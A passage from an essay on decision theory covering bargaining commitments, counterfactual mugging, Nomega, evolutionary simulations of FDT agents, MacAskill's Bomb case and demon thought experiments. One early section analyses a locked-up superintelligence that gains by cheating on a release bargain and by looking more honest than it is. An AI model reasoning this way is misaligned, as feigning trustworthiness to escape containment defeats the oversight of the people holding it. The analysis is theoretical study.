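Accepting unfair offers only some of the time doesn't give either player a reason to adopt a reasonable standard of fairness. Whatever the proposer demands, he can't average more than the share the responder considers fair for him, so the responder could decide that it deserves $9 and he deserves $1. A proposer who knew this would do best to ask for $1. But if he also thought he deserved $9 and demanded it, the responder would accept only about one time in nine. He would average just under $1, and the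 responder would average about 11 cents. The players would then race to commit to standards of fairness instead of numbers. They are seldom in the identical positions that make an even split look natural.

### When the stronger player can ignore the commitment

The human's 9 works because writing 1 is the machine's best response. If the machine could leave the game and earn $3.50 elsewhere, it would ignore any demand above $6. If it could trick the human into changing his number, or just take the money, his commitment might be worth nothing.

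A short parable about FDT and UDT makes a similar point. Omega's little sister, Omicron, puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another. She tells an FDT agent that it may take either box or both, and that she has already decided whether to fill the first. The agent takes both. This astonishes a CDT agent, who had heard that FDT agents take one box. But Omicron's actions didn't depend on how many boxes the agent would take, so the FDT agent would have gained nothing by leaving one behind. FDT and UDT agents give things up when the other party's behaviour depends on it, not out of a general fondness for cooperation.

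A weak agent can't get concessions from a superintelligence just by committing to something. Suppose someone has locked up a superintelligence and resolves to release it only if it will later hand over half of everything it gains. This gives the machine a reason to share only if the person can tell whether it will. Let h be the chance of release for a machine that would share, and t the chance for one that would cheat. If the most the machine could gain is 1, a machine that would share expects h/2 and one that would cheat expects t, so sharing is worthwhile only if h is more than twice t.

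If someone releases the machine because he has looked at its code and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will pay, he would have released a cheat with similar code just as readily. Then h and t are equal, and the machine does twice as well by cheating. A machine that can shape how it appears to him also has a reason to raise t by looking more honest than it is. In the number game, the weaker player only had to be easy to predict, but here he has to predict the stronger player. A person who understood a superintelligence that well might be able to build one that would help him without a bargain.

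## Counterfactual mugging and the predictor that rewards refusal

A UDT agent may give something up even when it knows it won't receive the reward for doing so. In counterfactual mugging, the other party would have paid that reward only if a coin had landed differently.

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. It will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on its answer.

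### Paying for a prize that is already lost

Before the toss, the two policies are worth

- Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

A UDT agent compares the policies of paying and refusing by their expected value before the coin flip, so it pays. A CDT agent that has seen tails refuses, because paying would lose it $100 and gain it nothing. An EDT agent refuses too. Its choice is still evidence about what Omega would have done on heads, but it knows the coin didn't land heads, so this evidence doesn't change how much money it expects to end up with.

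Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, payers get the $10,000 on heads with probability r and refusers get it with probability 1 − r, so paying is better if r is above 0.505.

The agent that pays in counterfactual mugging leaves $100 poorer, whereas an agent that takes one box when both are transparent leaves with a million dollars. Nesov also supposes that the coin lands tails in practically every parallel world, so the agent can't take comfort in a copy of itself getting the prize in one of them.

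With some warning, CDT and EDT agents could have committed themselves to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. But this agent had no warning, so it will pay only if its own decision procedure leads it to.

One commenter on Nesov's post asks the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega had kept the $10,000, with an apology, because the agent would have refused to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays, and the commenter thinks anyone who wants to be that sort of agent has to pay when the time comes. Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed, so paying now can't raise the chance of getting $10,000.

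A third gives a more everyday version. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you, one of the last two, with an even chance of winning $10,000. It loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Most people would probably pay him. But Bob is a friend who may do you other favours, and nothing in the story suggests that whether he would have handed over the winnings depends on whether you would have covered the loss.

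In a symmetric variant of the problem, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. Whichever way the coin lands, payers gain $9,900 and refusers get nothing. Nesov's version is harder to accept because the payer does worse than the refuser in the outcome that happened.

### Muggers who look for payers

The thought experiment assumes that Omega is honest, but an agent known to pay will attract dishonest people. One commenter on Nesov's post claimed to be Omega, said a coin had come up tails and asked every reader for $100, and another replied that they didn't believe it.

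Suppose a share f of muggers are frauds. They predict as well as Omega does, approach only people who will pay, and always claim that the coin landed tails. A policy of paying is then worth

(1 − f) × $4,950 − f × $100

on average, which is positive while f is below about 0.98.

| Share of frauds | Agent that always pays | CDT or EDT agent | UDT agent that knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
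| 50% | $2,425 | $0 | $2,425 |
| 90% | $405 | $0 | $405 |
| 98% | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| 99% | −$49.50 | $0 | $0 |

The expected gain from one honest mugger covers the losses to up to 49 frauds. Honest muggers ask for money only on tails, so at that ratio about 99% of the requests a payer receives are fraudulent. The payer should still pay every request if it can't tell which are honest.

An honest mugger whose coin has landed tails is hard to tell from a fraud, because both take $100 and leave. They differ only when the coin lands heads, so the agent has to look for people who have received the $10,000. An agent that has paid ten muggers and never been paid should be suspicious, because ten fair coins all land tails only about once in a thousand times.

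Nesov replies to a sceptic that the agent commits to paying in exactly the situation he described, not to paying everyone who asks. This helps if the agent can recognise that situation. If it can detect nine in ten frauds without turning away any honest muggers, paying the remaining muggers is worthwhile until frauds make up about 99.8% of all muggers.

The agent also has a reason to expect fraud. The game is zero-sum in money, so an honest mugger with a fair coin could profit on average only by asking for more than $10,000. A UDT agent would refuse that. A DEMON who wants money will therefore never honestly offer Nesov's deal. She will lie about the toss, or use a coin that lands heads less than about 1% of the time and hope the agent doesn't find out. Before it pays, the agent needs some evidence that the mugger isn't trying to make money.

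### Nomega

Nomega, a predictor from the comments on Nesov's post, predicts whether the agent would have paid Omega and gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused. It asks for nothing itself. Like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, it rewards agents for what they would do in a different game.

Suppose the agent's prior gives Omega a weight of q and Nomega the rest. The two policies are worth

- Pay Omega: q × $4,950
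- Refuse Omega: (1 − q) × $10,000

and paying is better only if q is above about 0.67. If the two are equally likely, refusing wins by $5,000 to $2,475. (A commenter on Nesov's post calculates that paying is best while Nomega's share is below 9/29, or 31%, but uses a demand of $1,000. With $100 the limit is about 33%.) CDT and EDT agents refuse Omega anyway, so they collect Nomega's money without having planned to.

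Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussion that he would lose Nomega's $10,000 only if Nomega predicted what he would do without knowing about it. If Nomega predicted what he would do knowing about its offer, he could take the offer into account and refuse Omega.

Critics conclude that UDT may not recommend paying. A UDT agent has to choose its policy before it learns which predictor exists, and it has no obvious reason to think Omega is more likely than Nomega. One critic compares the case for paying to Pascal's wager, which says one should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. The usual objection is that some other god might reward disbelief, much as Nomega rewards refusal.

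Defenders reply that this argument proves too much. Someone could just as easily invent a predictor who pays $50,000 to everyone who would pay Omega, or one who rewards people for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. With enough invented predictors, an updateless theory could recommend anything in any thought experiment, so the only workable approach is to leave out predictors the problem doesn't mention. People already do the same when they assess CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, where they ignore unmentioned events that could affect the boxes.

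Another reply is that the invented predictors cancel out. Suppose a third predictor, Metanomega, gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid Omega. Paying is then better if Nomega's weight minus Metanomega's is less than 0.495 times Omega's. If the agent has no reason to think either Nomega or Metanomega more likely than the other, it can ignore both.

A more technical defence relies on priors that favour simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. A description of Nomega has to include its interest in how people treat Omega, which makes it longer than a description of Omega alone. For the defence to work, Nomega's weight must be below 0.495 times Omega's, so its description need only be two bits longer. A critic objected that Nomega could predict the agent without simulating a meeting with Omega. The defender answered that any rule that refers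 to Omega will need extra bits.

The defender also argued that the agent has far more influence over Omega, whom it has met, than over Nomega. That argument works in simpler cases. Suppose a UDT agent expects to see a sign offering $5 for pressing a red button, which it thinks is probable but not certain, and instead sees one offering $5 for pressing a green button. It can press green without changing its prior, because its response to the green sign makes no difference in worlds where the sign offers money for pressing red. But its response to Omega makes a difference in worlds that contain Nomega, because Nomega bases its reward on that response. The critic seems right about this, so the defence must depend on giving Nomega a low weight.

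Such worries matter most in far-fetched problems. An agent that is likely to meet Omega can ignore a one-in-a-billion Nomega, but if Omega is also a one-in-a-billion possibility, Nomega may be just as likely.

### Which prior?

A UDT agent could use any of several priors. They differ in how much of what the agent knows it sets aside:

| What the agent sets aside | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
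|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$100 | $0 |
| How the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 |
| How the coin landed, and that it has met Omega | q × $4,950 | (1 − q) × $10,000 |

Nesov's calculation sets aside only how the coin landed. But the agent never has the beliefs this calculation uses, because it learns about Omega and the coin at the same time. One defender of paying accepts this and admits that there is no deep reason to set aside the toss while keeping the knowledge of Omega. UDT ideally sets aside everything. The defender argues that keeping the knowledge of Omega makes the problem solvable, and that an agent who knew a Nomega was operating should likewise keep that knowledge and refuse to pay.

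A commenter on Nesov's post poses a dilemma. If the agent doesn't update on having met Omega, it is relying on an out-of-date prior for no good reason. If it does update, it should also update on the coin, and then paying loses money. Another commenter answers that an updateless agent can still act differently in different situations, and that its policy for meeting Omega should depend mostly on Omega, because a meeting with Nomega also watching is much less likely. This answer addresses how likely Nomega is but doesn't explain why the agent should update on having met Omega and not on the coin.

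Paying is harder to justify if Omega uses arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose it looks up the 10,000th digit of pi and treats odd as heads and even as tails. The digit could never have been different, and anyone with a computer can find it. To see any value in paying, an agent has to reason from what it believed before it knew the digit. An agent that has always known the digit never had such beliefs, so it would have to imagine a version of itself that didn't know it.

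### Which dispositions spread

The prior could come from the environment. If agents that earn more leave more descendants, the surviving agents will have the dispositions that earned more against the predictors their ancestors met. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) reports simulations of this kind of competition between FDT and CDT agents.

In the first, 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. The agents were split equally among CDT agents, who always defected; unconditional cooperators; and FDT agents. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first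 generation, they averaged 6.8, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators.

After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with the odds favouring high earners, and 0.1% switched to a random type. FDT agents took over the population, though more slowly when they started as a small minority. Without the random switching, a nine-to-one majority of CDT agents stayed at about that ratio. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never cooperated and did no better than CDT agents. FDT agents began to win at about 65% accuracy.

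Topper's second simulation used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with $10,000 in place of the million and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. One-boxers average $9,910 and two-boxers $1,100, and FDT agents quickly took over even when the population began with none. FDT quickly won three of six runs with random prizes and random accuracy. In a third game, where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, the population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents, partly because Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore other CDT agents when working out the average.

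The simulations left out EDT, which would also have cooperated in some of these games. The predictor in Newcomb's problem followed a fixed rule, and no agent profited by finding one-boxers and cheating them. If Topper had added counterfactual mugging, payers would have spread as long as fewer than about 98% of muggers were frauds. But frauds would reproduce too, gaining $100 from each payer. Their numbers would grow until paying was no longer worthwhile, and agents that had inherited the habit would keep paying for some time afterwards.

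Although Topper hopes otherwise, results like these seem unlikely to settle arguments about what is rational, because causal theorists already agree that it can be better to be an agent who takes one box. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) points out that the best theory for an agent to follow depends on what the world is like. MacAskill, a philosopher, thinks it is a separate question which act is rational.

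### A bomb in plain view

In Bomb, MacAskill's main example, the agent can see that following a policy will certainly lead to a terrible outcome. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

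CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box even with the bomb in it. An agent with that policy would nearly always have found the box empty and kept its $100, while an agent that avoids the bomb nearly always pays. Avoiding the bomb is the better policy only if burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain of each act's payoff, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. Paying Omega after tails already violates this principle, but the agent loses only $100.

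Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, defends taking the bomb. He compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, which he calls its construction, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the situations the construction might produce. The error rate in Bomb is part of such an account, and it implies that almost no agent willing to take the bomb will ever face one.

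MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. If someone's prior is that they prefer avocado sandwiches, but they then taste both and prefer hummus, they should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that UDT also recommends hummus, because the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better by the prior than "choose avocado whatever happens". This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the policy that looks best beforehand doesn't recommend the act that looks best afterwards.

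Another commenter asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken the left box. An agent that finds a bomb there therefore knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and even a UDT agent avoids it. The dispute arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, because the agent might then be the simulation. An agent that cared only about itself would still avoid the bomb, since it would burn if it were real and the simulation would end whatever it chose. The commenter observes that UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". People may well have such values, so UDT may be a poor fit for them even if it suits some other agents.

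*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having Omega predict what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. Its author imagines someone who weeps, curses Omega and reaches for the glitter bomb, but then, out of loyalty to an earlier self, takes the real bomb. The author leaves open whether anyone could actually do this, but thinks the general commitment clearly requires it.

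A real person would have good reason to avoid the bomb. One commenter on MacAskill's essay says that someone in this position is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose the agent values its life at $10 million, and its prior includes a chance d that the predictor was a fraud who placed the bomb by tossing a coin. A policy of taking the left box even when it holds the bomb then costs d × $5 million on average, while a policy of avoiding the bomb costs about $100. Avoiding it is better if d is above one in 50,000. Hardly anyone could be confident enough in a claim about a trillion trillion predictions to put d below that, so in any realistic version a UDT agent would pay the $100. This doesn't defend UDT against MacAskill's example, in which the agent has no such doubts.

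FDT's advice also requires the simulation to count as the same computation as the agent's own decision. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same computation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. If its users read the sign as we do, the two calculators compute different things, but if they read it as meaning the opposite, the calculators compute the same thing in different notations. Demski agrees that this is a serious challenge, but thinks we need some account of which computation a system is running for other reasons too, such as to say whether it is suffering.

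MacAskill proposes judging dispositions and acts separately, each by its causal consequences. An agent could then have good reason to become the sort that keeps promises or refuses blackmail, even if some of the acts that follow are irrational. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that this fails in counterfactual mugging if the agent hasn't prepared for it. Once the agent knows that the coin has landed tails, a disposition to pay can no longer have good consequences. MacAskill could accept this, since he doesn't think the agent should pay.

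### The demon that creates people who will harm themselves

In a later example, the person choosing has no earlier self whose commitment they could keep. In the discussion under the 2023 post *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, its author, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a demon that creates people only if it predicts they will cut off their own legs. Being created is very good for them, and cutting off their legs benefits nobody. Bentham's Bulldog thinks someone who already exists has no reason to do it.

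A commenter disagreed, at least if the demon is the kind of predictor FDT is meant for. The commenter added that even a demon who could predict only what people would write on the forum would create the commenter and not Bentham's Bulldog. Bentham's Bulldog accepted that it is better to be the type of person the demon creates, but denied that this makes the act rational.

The commenter then argued that the example undermines itself, because it concerns what someone who would refuse should do after the demon has created them, and a reliable demon would never have created such a person. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the demon could make one mistake in a million. The commenter replied that someone who finds they are the mistake can keep their legs, but has only been lucky, and that relying on such luck is not a good general strategy for winning.

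Both sides can agree that if existing is worth V and losing one's legs reduces that value by L, people disposed to cut off their legs get V − L almost every time, while people disposed to refuse get V one time in a million. The disposition to cut has the higher expected value unless L is nearly as large as V. But this calculation counts never being created as a loss of V, and nobody suffers that loss. Among the people the demon has created, the few who refuse are better off than everyone else. In Bomb, by contrast, agents who avoid the bomb exist and are $100 poorer.

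The commitment reading of FDT doesn't help here either, because nobody can make a resolution before they exist, even though people can resolve today to keep bargains with any demon they might meet later. The commenter admitted being tempted by a "superstitious" belief that refusing would make them wink out of existence, which they thought false but useful. Both found it easier to say that one should program an AI that might face such demons to keep the bargain.

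Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a version in which the person has a past. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those she expects to cut off a leg thirty years later, for no benefit. The essay argues that cutting off the leg can't make someone more likely to wake up when they have already been awake for thirty years. It also rejects the reply that they might be the predictor's simulation, because one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and because a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care whether the real person wakes.

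Someone who knew about the predictor before falling asleep should commit to losing the leg if waking is worth more to them than the leg and they have no other way to persuade her. But if she can choose what to ask for, they should commit only to losses they consider reasonable. Otherwise, she will demand nearly everything, like the human who writes 9. The limit helps only if she learns of it before she chooses and would rather accept it and wake them than leave them asleep.
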